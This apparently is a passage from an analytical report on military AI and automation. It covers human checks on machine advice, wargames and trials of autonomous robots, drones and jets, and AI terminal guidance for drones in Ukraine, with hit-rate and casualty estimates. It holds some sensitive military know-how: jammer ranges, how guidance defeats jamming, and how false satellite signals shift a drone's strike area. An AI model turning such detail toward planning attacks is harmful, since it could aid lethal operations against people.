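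Distrust of automation has also killed people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. People also make such errors without software. Newdick describes how two American fighter pilots flew past a pair of US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Patriot cases therefore do not show that crews without automation would have done better, and such crews would probably have hit fewer of the nine missiles.

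### Human approval as a check

Each kind of study covers something the others miss. The War College games let observers hear why a team kept a bad plan, but too few teams played to show how often this happens. The survey experiments can estimate how often people follow wrong advice, but their participants risked nothing and had no commander waiting for an answer. The accident inquiries reconstruct decisions made in real danger, but they cover only failures. On their own, they make trusting the system look like a worse policy than it was, because crews with the same software and training also stopped at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles, according to the Defense Science Board's review of Patriot's performance throughout the war.

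Most cadets kept their own answer when the software gave wrong advice, and the strategists at the War College softened the machine's policy, so the evidence does not suggest that people will accept whatever a machine proposes. People are much better at catching errors when they can see the answer for themselves. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only a symbol on a screen and a minute to think about it. An officer who approves AI-proposed targets in a war, using a display that the same software has filled in, may be closer to that crew's position than to the cadets'.

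An officer's approval is a real check on machine advice if the officer has separate information, enough time to use it, and permission to say no. A signature doesn't show that these conditions were met. Kahn and colleagues point out that staff procedures can also remove the check, even if the officer is unbiased, if the procedures tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

An armed force could test how well officers screen machine advice by planting deliberately wrong recommendations in exercises and counting how many the officers catch. It would also have to count the good recommendations they refuse, since an officer who rejects everything will catch every error. But if the software is wrong only once in a thousand times, an exercise of practical length would need a much higher error rate. Officers who meet an error every hour will look harder than those who meet one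 a month, so the catch rate would probably be higher in an exercise than in service.

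## Games and live trials of autonomous vehicles and aircraft

Armed forces and companies have also tested vehicles and aircraft that act with little or no human approval. Some of these tests are board games and others use live explosives. In nearly all of them, the organisers decide what information the machine receives and what the enemy may do, and the lessons about tactics depend heavily on both choices.

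### RAND's robot company

For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues at RAND had players fight two company-sized battles between American and Russian forces. They adapted the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to cover robotic combat vehicles (armed ground vehicles without a crew). According to *Bringing Robotic Warfare Into Combat Formations* (2021), by Army robotics specialists Wallace and Mills, the game was set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, and an American rifle company with robots and drones attacked a Russian company in a concealed position.

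In the baseline game, soldiers steered the robots by radio. Each control vehicle could steer only two robots, needed a direct line of sight to them, and lost control if the enemy jammed the signal. In the other game, the robots moved, found targets and fired without human help. In a later journal version, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) note that the Army "does not presently envision" this capability.

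The remotely controlled robots had weaknesses that an enemy could easily exploit, many of them built into the rules. Keller (2021), in *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are*, points out that destroying a control vehicle also disables its robots. If a company had four control vehicles and eight robots, four hits could stop all twelve, whereas the enemy would need twelve hits if the robots were autonomous. Wallace and Mills quote the RAND report's statement that the autonomous robots "never failed to do what the players wanted". They call the result little more than a foregone conclusion, and they are right, because the game compared robots that had realistic faults with robots that had almost none. Two games are also too few to separate the effect of the robots from luck and the players' skill.

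The players sent the robots ahead as armed scouts and often explicitly as bait. A hidden gun crew that fires at a robot gives away its position, and the attacker has risked no lives to find it. This helps only if the attacker can then hit the gun. The American side had limited reconnaissance and artillery, so the Russians could stay where they were. A company with more of both might have forced them to move, and the players might then have found other uses for the robots.

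Robots used as bait must also be cheap. Keller asks what happens if robots become too valuable to lose. A commander would probably hold them back.

Wallace and Mills argue that the Army should not wait for full autonomy. They compare robots to the crude night-vision devices of the Vietnam War, which gave soldiers decades of practice before good ones arrived. Both men worked on Army robots, and they give no figures for their claim that experiments have proved robots make units more lethal and harder to destroy. Their point about practice is still sound, since the players at RAND changed their tactics after only a few hours of discussing what the robots could do.

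Live trials partly supported both sides of this argument. According to Breaking Defense (2022), an experimental Army robot did well enough at a training centre in Germany that Wallace wanted doctrine for fighting enemy robots. But Breaking Defense also quotes Douglas Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, who called the radio link "foundational" and said the ground is a far harder environment than the air. RAND's rules exaggerated the reliability of autonomous robots, but the penalty for radio control was justified.

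### From simulated dogfights to real jets

Aircraft have fewer obstacles to avoid than ground vehicles, and the software for flying them has progressed further. In August 2020, in a contest staged by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, a program from the American company Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset.

The simulator gave the program the opponent's exact position and movement at every moment, which no pilot gets in combat. A real pilot can lose sight of an aircraft behind the tail or against the sun. Exact, current positions matter a great deal in a gun fight because an F-16, which is about 15 metres long, travels 50 metres in a quarter of a second at 200 metres per second. A shot aimed at a position that old can pass more than three aircraft lengths behind. The program also did not have to identify the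 other aircraft, because the only one in the sky was an enemy. It often attacked head-on, which training rules forbid human pilots to do because of the risk of collision.

DARPA and the Air Force put AI software trained in simulation into the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it manoeuvred against a crewed F-16 at distances down to about 600 metres, with safety pilots aboard. The flights showed that such software could control a real jet close to another one. They provided less evidence about who would win a fight, because DARPA did not disclose the winner. The X-62A also had no radar at the time, so the software depended on a data link for the other aircraft's position, which an enemy would not send.

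Most modern air combat takes place at longer range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents* (Felstead, 2026) describes trials of this kind of combat that began on 28 May 2025. Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter against a crewed Gripen D and signalled to the Gripen E's pilot when to fire. The flights took place in controlled airspace, which removed one of the hardest parts of a long-range shot, deciding whether a distant radar contact is an enemy, a friend or an airliner.

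Saab, which makes the Gripen, now trains its own programs on 1,152 graphics processors. Its head of advanced programmes, Peter Nilsson, said that one hour in the simulator used to yield 1,200 hours of practice and can now yield a billion. With that much practice available, the main limit may be the simulator's accuracy. If it gives an enemy missile too short a range, the program will learn to turn away too late, and more practice will reinforce the mistake. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a RAND study of mission planning, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) warned of a trade-off between a simulator's speed and how well its lessons transfer to the real world. They also found that the rewards used in training can change a program's behaviour in unexpected ways. For instance, a program rewarded only for kills might accept losses that no commander would.

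### Uncrewed wingmen in 2026

The US Air Force has moved from experimenting with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, to buying them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that General Atomics and Anduril won production contracts in June, and that the Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. That is few compared with the 950 cheap aircraft in the Lanchester example.

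Anduril's YFQ-44A fired a missile in July and General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired one in November, each at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Such a test can show that a missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the two exchange data correctly. It provides little evidence about whether the drone could find a real fighter that was jamming its radar, or whether a pilot busy with his own fight could direct the drone.

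Emerald Flag, an exercise due in December 2026, should come closer to answering the second question. It is the drones' first large-scale exercise, and *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes it as a new chance to test how they work with crewed aircraft. The Air Force has said it will release only limited details afterwards. The software may also matter more than the aircraft. *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Air Force chose six companies to supply the programs that carry out missions, and a good result with one program would not show that the other five work.

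### Ground robots and swarms

Ground trials have begun to include poor communications. In February 2026 the European Defence Agency tested armed ground robots for ten days in the snow about 180 kilometres north of Oslo, with participants from nine countries. *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*, from the Norwegian defence research institute (FFI), says that both autonomous and remotely operated vehicles took part and that their links were degraded. RAND's two kinds of robot differed most when links were degraded, so a published count of the missions each kind completed would be a better test of RAND's result than another board game.

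Swarm trials mostly test how many drones one person can control. According to the manufacturer's account in Prus, *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, one operator in Florida sent three drones to destroy three targets at the same time on 13 January 2026. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* links the trial to Swarm Forge, one of the projects in Hegseth's strategy. Saab claims that one soldier can control up to 100 reconnaissance drones (heise online, *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*), but the demonstration video shows ten (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*).

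If an operator takes 20 seconds to check and approve a target, approving one target for each of three armed drones takes one minute. Doing the same for 100 drones takes 33 minutes, which is longer than many small drones can fly. An operator with 100 drones would have to approve targets in groups, share the work with others or set rules before launch.

The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes a 2026 British trial in which a swarm's findings went to a British server that passed them directly to American and Australian servers. Faster sharing helps allies strike the same target sooner, but it also means false reports spread more quickly.

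### The Swedish drone and the area on the map

A Swedish trial in January 2026 tested setting rules before launch. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that a small drone from BAE Systems flew over a snowy test range and found several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) adds that the limits included an area people had drawn on a map.

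Under the Pentagon's directive, this drone would count as autonomous because no operator selected the vehicle. Since the 1990s, Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radars that no operator selected, but a radar emits a signal the weapon can detect, while the Swedish drone had to recognise a vehicle by its appearance alone.

Scaleout, the company that supplied the software, explains how such a system works in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The article describes a different drone and different targets, so it may concern another flight. A small onboard computer examines about 30 camera images a second and labels the vehicles it recognises. It then estimates their distance from their apparent size:

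distance = focal length × real height / height in the image

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a radar vehicle 3 metres high that appears 10 pixels tall is 300 metres away. The estimate depends on identifying the object correctly, because a van 2 metres high that appears the same size is only 200 metres away. Single estimates were wrong by up to 5 percent, but the software located targets to within 1 or 2 metres by averaging many of them. If the drone loses sight of a target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

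The software chooses between targets by scoring each one on weighted criteria that people can set for the mission. Suppose a staff values a radar at 10 and a command vehicle at 6, and the software multiplies each value by its confidence that it has identified the target correctly. A radar identified with 60 percent confidence scores 6.0, and a command vehicle identified with 95 percent confidence scores 5.7. The drone therefore attacks the less certain target because of weights that people set, although no person chose that target.

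The human decision therefore moves from the moment of the strike to the planning stage, when the staff chooses the area, the time and the types of target. By drawing a boundary on the map, the staff tries to set in advance the precise conditions that Goldfarb and Lindsay require for judgment. Staffs already mark areas where artillery may or may not fire. For an autonomous drone, they would also have to predict who will enter the area before the mission ends.

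Planners then have to consider safety when they set the length of the mission. If six civilian trucks an hour cross the area and the software mistakes 5 percent of trucks for targets, a 20-minute search will meet two trucks and has about a 10 percent chance of at least one mistake. A two-hour search will meet twelve, and the chance rises to 46 percent. A smaller area or a shorter search reduces the risk but makes the drone more likely to find nothing. The boundary restricts friendly troops too, because a company that advances faster than planned could enter an area where drones are still searching for targets.

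This arrangement saves time at the end of the kill chain by adding work at the start. An intelligence officer must know the traffic, a lawyer must assess an area instead of a single target, and neighbouring units must know when to stay out of it. If the situation changes after launch, the drone will follow the old plan unless someone can reach it by radio.

### Jamming, deception and an enemy who adapts

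The Swedish drone's communications link stayed up throughout the trial, according to InternetUA, although the headline of Downing (2026), *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, says that the drone needed no outside communications. The trial showed that the software could choose and strike a target without instructions, but not how it would behave once jamming had removed the pilot's ability to stop it.

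False satellite signals can also make the boundary unreliable, because a drone uses its estimated position to stay inside the permitted area. If the signals shift that estimate by 500 metres, the area in which the drone will attack also shifts by 500 metres, perhaps onto a village that the staff had excluded. A fair trial would feed the drone false positions and record whether it broke off the attack.

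Deception is harder to include because the organisers have to invent good tricks against their own machine. Scaleout says that heavy fog challenged its detection software and that camouflage or new types of vehicle will make the software less accurate over time, but it doesn't report how many targets the software missed or how many false alarms it raised. Picking the best target from several real vehicles on a test range is easier for a drone than picking out a real vehicle from among decoys.

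Scaleout's remedy is to retrain the software in the field. Each battalion would train on its own images and share only the changes to the model, so that camouflage seen by one unit would improve recognition for all. Whether this helps depends on how quickly units can retrain compared with how often the enemy changes its camouflage. If an enemy adopts new camouflage every ten days and retraining takes seven, the drones will have a suitable model for three days in ten. Nobody has published a trial that makes this comparison, although the war in Ukraine supplies the conditions for one. Investigators there have already examined a Russian drone that reportedly chose its own target (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*).

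An exercise in Sweden showed how much a capable opponent can change a result, though people flew the drones. Ukrainian drone pilots joined Swedish-led manoeuvres on the island of Gotland in May 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Ukrainian drone pilots turn a military exercise in Sweden into a critical* (2026). In the Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game*, members of a Ukrainian team say they spotted attacking NATO armour and destroyed it, under the rules of the game, before it reached their positions, and began to lose count after 30 pieces of equipment. They say they also found all the squads that flew NATO's fixed-wing drones, so the attackers "couldn't see anything". An enemy could counter an autonomous drone in the same way, by finding the people who launch it, but a trial against vehicles on a test range doesn't test this tactic.

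## Semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest source of combat evidence on semi-autonomous weapons, and each side faces an enemy who adapts within weeks. Much of the effect credited to AI comes from drones that a person steers all the way to the target. The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge, flown by a pilot whose goggles show the view from its camera. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. The number of these drones and their cameras explain most of the change in tactics. AI's main contribution so far is in the last few hundred metres of the flight.

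### The final approach

An FPV pilot needs a working radio link until impact, and the link is most likely to fail just before then. As the drone descends, hills and buildings can block the signal. Russian units also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, according to Kateryna Bondar's CSIS paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cross 300 metres, during which the pilot can neither see its video nor steer it. Even a good link can lag by two or three seconds, and a drone at that speed flies 33 to 50 metres in that time.

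With terminal guidance, the pilot no longer needs the link to the drone for the final stretch of the flight. The pilot flies until the target is in view, marks it on the screen and flips a switch. In a module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, one algorithm then follows the marked object from one video frame to the next and another flies the drone towards it. The module costs about $50 to $100. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot locked onto a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car.

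This module takes over for roughly the last 500 metres, so the pilot can hand over control before the drone comes within range of the jammer. A defender could use a jammer that reaches 600 metres, but it would have to cover four times the area of one that reaches 300. The autonomous functions are also easier to learn than flying an FPV drone by hand, which takes long practice. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use them in 30 minutes to a day.

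The pilot still has to fly the drone to the area and find a target worth hitting. The software is also not very precise, so the drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point.

*Ukranian Drones* describes a 2025 combat case in which a Bumblebee drone lost the link to its operator while diving at a building that Russian soldiers were using. The drone kept going and hit an outer wall, after drones steered by people had missed. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone inside.

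Armies can also counter jamming without AI. A fibre-optic drone receives the pilot's commands through a hair-thin glass cable that it unreels as it flies, so jammers cannot block them. A Ukrainian radio expert first documented Russian drones of this type in March 2024. However, the spool is heavy and the cable catches on trees.

### How many drones carry guidance

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Bondar estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025), but the government had published no target.

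Neither side publishes the share of its drones that carry terminal guidance, so the figure for late 2026 is unknown, but the trend is upward. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use of terminal guidance on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range "middle-strike" drones to the spring of 2026. NPR reported that dozens of Ukrainian units had The Fourth Law's drone by October 2026, but the number of units does not show how many of the drones they had.

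The share of drones guided by fibre-optic cable gives a rough idea of how many others still need protection from jamming. According to Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026), 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses are fibre-optic, up from about a fifth. If that share held for every force, at most 30 percent of drones would need AI to get past a jammer, but the National Guard may not be typical. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the fibre-optic share in April at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, without giving a source.

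Sources agree more about what the software does. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes battlefield AI as still mainly "human-in-the-loop". ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* finds that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. A National Guard developer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* listed tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance as existing capabilities.

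### The share of losses

Molloy attributes 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to tactical drones, the same range Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds had given in RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, which covers 2024. Molloy also attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties to tactical drones. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, puts the share of casualties at 70 to 80 percent. A Latvian intelligence service gives the same range for both sides, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties*. In *Drone Wars*, Tugendhat cites President Volodymyr Zelensky as the source for the figure of roughly 80 percent of Russian losses.

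These figures come from five sources but are not five independent counts, and they may agree because they have a common origin. Ukraine's government and armed forces hold most of the footage and strike reports, and they want allies to pay for more drones. Latvia supports Ukraine, and Molloy interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers and recommends that other countries learn from Ukraine's drone industry and, where appropriate, work with it. The figures may still be about right.

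The method of counting also affects how many kills are credited to drones. Drones film their own attacks, so drone units can prove a hit more easily than artillery units can. If a mine stops a vehicle and a drone burns it, the drone may get the credit. Counts can also understate the role of drones, which supply 86 percent of Ukrainian commanders' targeting data, by Molloy's figure, and so contribute to many artillery kills.

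Drones' share of casualties can also rise when drones do no more damage than before. Suppose drones cause 60 casualties a week and all other weapons together cause another 60, so drones account for half. If a shell shortage cuts the other weapons' total to 30, the drones' share rises to two-thirds. Ukraine has had such shortages, which were one reason it came to depend on FPV drones.

Almost none of the equipment losses in 2024 were due to AI. Drones already accounted for 60 to 70 percent of those losses, but only about one drone in 200 had AI guidance. Even if AI-guided drones were five times as likely to hit as ordinary ones, they would have made only about 2.5 percent of drone hits. AI must have contributed more since then, but nobody has published a separate figure for its share.

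### Hit rates with and without guidance

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but the companies sell the navigation modules and the military wants more of them. Nover notes in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Bondar once advised Ukraine's government on defence and innovation. Nobody has released the sortie records behind the estimate.

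Kirichenko gives a smaller improvement, from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent, and does not say who measured it. The only count with a clear method dates from before guidance became common. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in late 2024 and early 2025, kept a tally and published it on War on the Rocks. He had no product to sell and came home partly disillusioned.

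| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, main estimate | 10–20 percent | 70–80 percent | Interviews with Ukrainian military and companies |
| CSIS, FPV operators | 10–15 percent for most missions, 30–50 percent for highly skilled pilots | Not given | Interviews at the front |
| Kirichenko | 30–50 percent | About 80 percent | Not stated |
| War on the Rocks | 43 percent of sorties flown, 20–30 percent of those requested | Not given | One volunteer's tally |

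The two estimates of the gain are compatible if they describe different pilots. If guidance raises an average pilot's hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, that pilot hits five times as often, while a very good pilot who improves from 40 to 80 percent hits twice as often. Guidance partly replaces skill, so it most helps an army that has lost its experienced pilots or is training many new ones.

The same difference affects the cost. A pilot who hits 12 percent of the time needs about eight drones per hit, and at 75 percent, the number falls to about 1.3. This matches Bondar's statement that one or two drones now do what used to take eight or nine. Jajcay's team, which hit 43 percent of the time, already needed only about 2.3.

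Some published forecasts are well above these numbers. Breaking Defense wrote that putting guidance on half of Ukraine's drones, making them three or four times as likely to hit, would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But if half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit and the other half does not change, total hits rise only 2.5-fold. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI can make a force 10,000 times more effective, but gave no basis for the figure.

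A hit rate also depends on which flights it includes. Jajcay's two figures imply that his team turned down between 30 and 53 percent of requests because of weather, technical faults or jamming. Terminal guidance would not remove all of these obstacles, such as fog. Suppose that 70 of 100 drones reach the area and find a target, and that the software then hits 90 percent of the time. A manufacturer and a brigade could correctly report different hit rates, 90 percent of the 70 drones that found a target and 63 percent of all 100.

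Sources also disagree about whether the drones can hit moving targets. Ukrainian developers told Bondar that their modules could hit vehicles travelling at 64 or even 80 kilometres an hour. But the subheading of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* states that AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet". The test that NPR watched suggests progress since then, although the car was driving along a dirt road in a field the company had chosen.

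Hit rates can also fall as the enemy adapts, and the clearest case is GMLRS, an American guided rocket. Nearly 70 percent of its shots succeeded in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often about 8 percent in 2025, according to Ukrainian military data given to RUSI researchers and reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Hit rates for drones with terminal guidance need not fall in the same way, because these drones no longer use the link that a jammer would break, but smoke, netting, decoys and interceptors can still defeat them.

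If brigades received the modules at different times, the Ukrainian army could produce a much better estimate of the software's effect by comparing hits per launch over the same weeks between brigades that had the modules and brigades still waiting for them. This would separate that effect from changes in weather and Russian jamming.

### Tactics under constant observation

Drones have changed how soldiers behave in ways that are mostly accepted even by people who disagree about AI. Both armies watch the front almost constantly, and a reconnaissance drone can correct artillery fire so well that Ukrainian gunners may need only a few rounds for a target that once took dozens. Troops spread out because gathering in one place invites attack.

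The danger also extends far behind the front line. Kirichenko describes a Ukrainian plan for a 15-kilometre "kill zone" in which Russian troops could not move undetected, which Ukraine hopes to extend to 40 kilometres. By January 2026 fibre-optic drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy cites later reports of ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres. Axe writes that middle-strike drones with AI targeting have been hitting Russian supply convoys since the spring, across a zone about 240 kilometres deep.

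Attackers therefore tend to move in small groups. Russian infantry try to infiltrate between Ukrainian positions, and the analyst Rob Lee told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine has developed techniques to stop them. A few people on foot are harder to find than a column of vehicles, and a drone that finds them kills fewer people. But they can carry little ammunition and may not be able to hold the ground they take.

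Resupply has become one of the hardest tasks. According to Molloy, by 2024 any visible truck on large parts of the Ukrainian front drew immediate fire. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* credits Russian drones with partly cutting the roads that supply the front, which armies used to need aircraft to do. Some Ukrainian brigades now send supplies by heavy drone at night, in loads of up to 15 kilograms. This saves drivers' lives, but replacing one three-tonne truckload takes at least 200 flights.

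Fibre-optic drones have led to new tactics. A pilot can land one beside a road, wait for a vehicle and then take off to attack it. Soldiers cannot jam the drone, so they shoot at it with hunting shotguns. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, the drones had to fly slowly to keep their cables free, which made them easier to hit. Around Pokrovsk, so much discarded cable covered the ground that it got tangled in vehicles' running gear and stopped them.

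Both sides also use drones to shoot down each other's drones. A Ukrainian unit first brought down a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024, and interceptor drones have since become a regular part of air defence. An interceptor costs $1,000 to $5,000, while Russia's Shahed attack drones cost about $35,000. Even if a crew needs three interceptors to bring down one Shahed, they cost less than half as much as the Shahed. Near the front, interceptors also shoot down reconnaissance drones, which protects infantry and guns as much as shooting down attack drones does.

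Deception remains possible despite this observation. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian trenches near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, recount that drones first dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices. The attack then came from a direction the Russians did not expect and took the trench without any soldier crossing the line. According to CSIS, people steered every robot remotely, although the attack looked autonomous.

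Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that adds ambiguity from deception that makes one false story attractive. Constant observation probably favours the first kind. An army cannot easily hide a hundred trucks, but it can add a hundred decoys and leave the enemy unsure which are real. A single false story has to match all the enemy's drone footage, satellite images and intercepted phone calls.

It is unclear whether AI helps against decoys. Bondar writes that recognition software can pick out decoys and camouflaged targets that fool the human eye, but also that camouflage confuses both software and people. Basic terminal guidance does not help, because it steers the drone to whatever the pilot has locked onto, even if that is a wooden howitzer.

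### Slow advances and strikes in depth

In an offensive, commanders traditionally mass several brigades, break through at one point and send reserves through the gap. Drones can now find and attack the brigades as they assemble and the reserves as they move forward. The Latvian intelligence service concluded that drones make the war more dynamic at the tactical level but a strategic breakthrough less likely.

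Russia's slow advance is consistent with drones impeding its attacks, although mines, trenches and artillery also slow an advance. Russian forces took 141 square kilometres in April 2026, according to DeepState, a Ukrainian monitoring group. Spread along a front of about 1,100 kilometres, that is an average advance of about 125 metres in the month. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who has an interest in reporting a high number, said his forces killed or seriously wounded 35,203 Russian soldiers that month, or about 250 for each square kilometre taken.

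Planners now have to decide who may jam which radio bands, where and when. FPV drones used two main bands in 2023 but have since spread across 300 to 1,200 megahertz, more than the available jammers can cover. Ukraine's jammers also interfere with its own drones, as the commander of its Unmanned Systems Forces has complained. One soldier told Molloy that his unit often sends a single drone to destroy the enemy's jamming station before the others follow.

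Long-range strikes need even more preparation, and in this part of the war cheap weapons have added to the work of planning staffs. A drone operator told Bondar that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with a minute-by-minute schedule. Routes often have more than 1,000 waypoints, and the drones must cross a strip of jamming 60 kilometres wide. Against heavily defended targets, Ukraine often has to send more than 100 drones along one line of approach to exhaust the defences before the main weapons arrive.

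### Revolution or evolution

Michael Horowitz's "precise mass" is the best-known version of the argument that drone warfare in Ukraine is a revolution. Supporters of the argument point to the drones' share of losses and to attacks deep inside Russia. *Precise Mass in Action*, a study of Ukraine's one-way attack drones in the RUSI Journal, finds that the current generation can have a strategic impact on the defender. Molloy, who calls the change "a structural shift", reports that strikes on at least 15 refineries between January and May 2026 left nearly 40 percent of Russia's primary refining capacity offline, but elsewhere in the study cites an estimate of about a third from Ukrainian officials and analysts.

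Before AI guidance became common, several scholars had argued that warfare was evolving rather than undergoing a revolution. The political scientist Stephen Biddle wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that losses and advances in Ukraine resembled those of earlier great wars, and that outcomes still depended on how well troops dispersed, dug in and combined their weapons. Antonio Calcara and colleagues had concluded in 2022, from wars such as those in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, that drones remained vulnerable to air defence and jamming and did not give attackers a general advantage. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security reached a similar conclusion about Ukraine in 2024.

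In CIGI's *Obstructive Warfare* (2024), the retired US Army officer Amos Fox argues that early successes mislead because attacks from above work best on tightly packed forces moving along predictable roads, such as Armenian troops in 2020 and Russian columns in early 2022. The Russians then adapted, jamming and air defence largely sidelined Ukraine's big Turkish drones, and by that summer the front had nearly stopped moving. Fox expects better sensors to make wars longer by driving armies into trenches and cities, where they are hard to hit from the air.

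Developments since 2024 have weakened two of the sceptics' arguments. Axe writes that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. Controlling drones through fibre-optic cable solves it too. Fibre-optic drones can also fly down stairs and into basements, which makes the shelters that Fox's argument depends on less safe. However, clearing a town by searching one cellar at a time with a drone is slow, and someone still has to occupy each cellar afterwards.

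The sceptics' best reply is that a weapon can kill many soldiers without winning the war. Artillery caused most of the casualties on the Western Front in the First World War, but for years it did not break the stalemate. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a speaker attributes part of Ukraine's recent success in holding its positions to better use of drones, but much more of it to combining drones with infantry, artillery and other tools. This is close to Biddle's view. Those who see drones as a revolution can answer that artillery also forced every army of 1914 to reorganise by 1918, and they say drones are doing the same now.

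Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a revolution. There is strong evidence that drones have changed how both armies move, hide and supply themselves, but they have not yet given either side a quick victory. The evidence about AI indicates that guidance restores much of the accuracy that radio-controlled drones lost to jamming, which is a smaller claim than either camp usually discusses. The strikes on supply convoys since the spring may matter more. Axe thinks they may be decisive, but he gives no figures for how much they have reduced the supplies reaching the Russian front.

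### Other wars

Ukraine's front has features that another war might lack. Neither air force can operate freely over it, and it has moved slowly for years, so drone crews have had time to learn the ground and build up stocks. A country with a strong air force could bomb factories, depots and headquarters from the first day, and its army might advance before the defenders had organised their drones. But a few people in a cellar are a poor target for an expensive bomb, and which effect is larger has not yet been tested in war.

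Ukraine's cheap interceptors also work partly because Shaheds have to fly a long way. At 180 kilometres an hour, a Shahed takes more than three hours to cover 600 kilometres but only 20 minutes to cover 60. Experts cited by Forces News warn that over shorter distances, such as those in the Baltic states, NATO would need thousands of interceptors, at prohibitive cost.

Most of Ukraine's small drones would have too short a range for use at sea. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, while Molloy reports a range of 40 to 50 kilometres for the better fibre-optic models. Attacking a warship also requires a much larger warhead than attacking a truck, and warships carry their own guns and jammers. But recognition software might identify ships more easily than tanks, because a ship stands out more clearly against open water than a tank does among trees. Ukraine has already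 hit Russian warships with drones, though Bondar lists autonomy at sea and under water among the problems Ukraine's industry has yet to solve.

The American company Skydio built its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, and in Ukraine Russian jammers cut its links, which ruined its reputation with the troops. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing the X2's successor.

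## AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

In Ukraine, AI mostly steers a drone after a person has picked the target. In American and Israeli air campaigns, it is used earlier, when staffs decide what to strike. The evidence on this earlier use is thinner, because armed forces seldom disclose which strikes involved the software, and much of what journalists have learned comes from unnamed officials.

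### Maven along the kill chain

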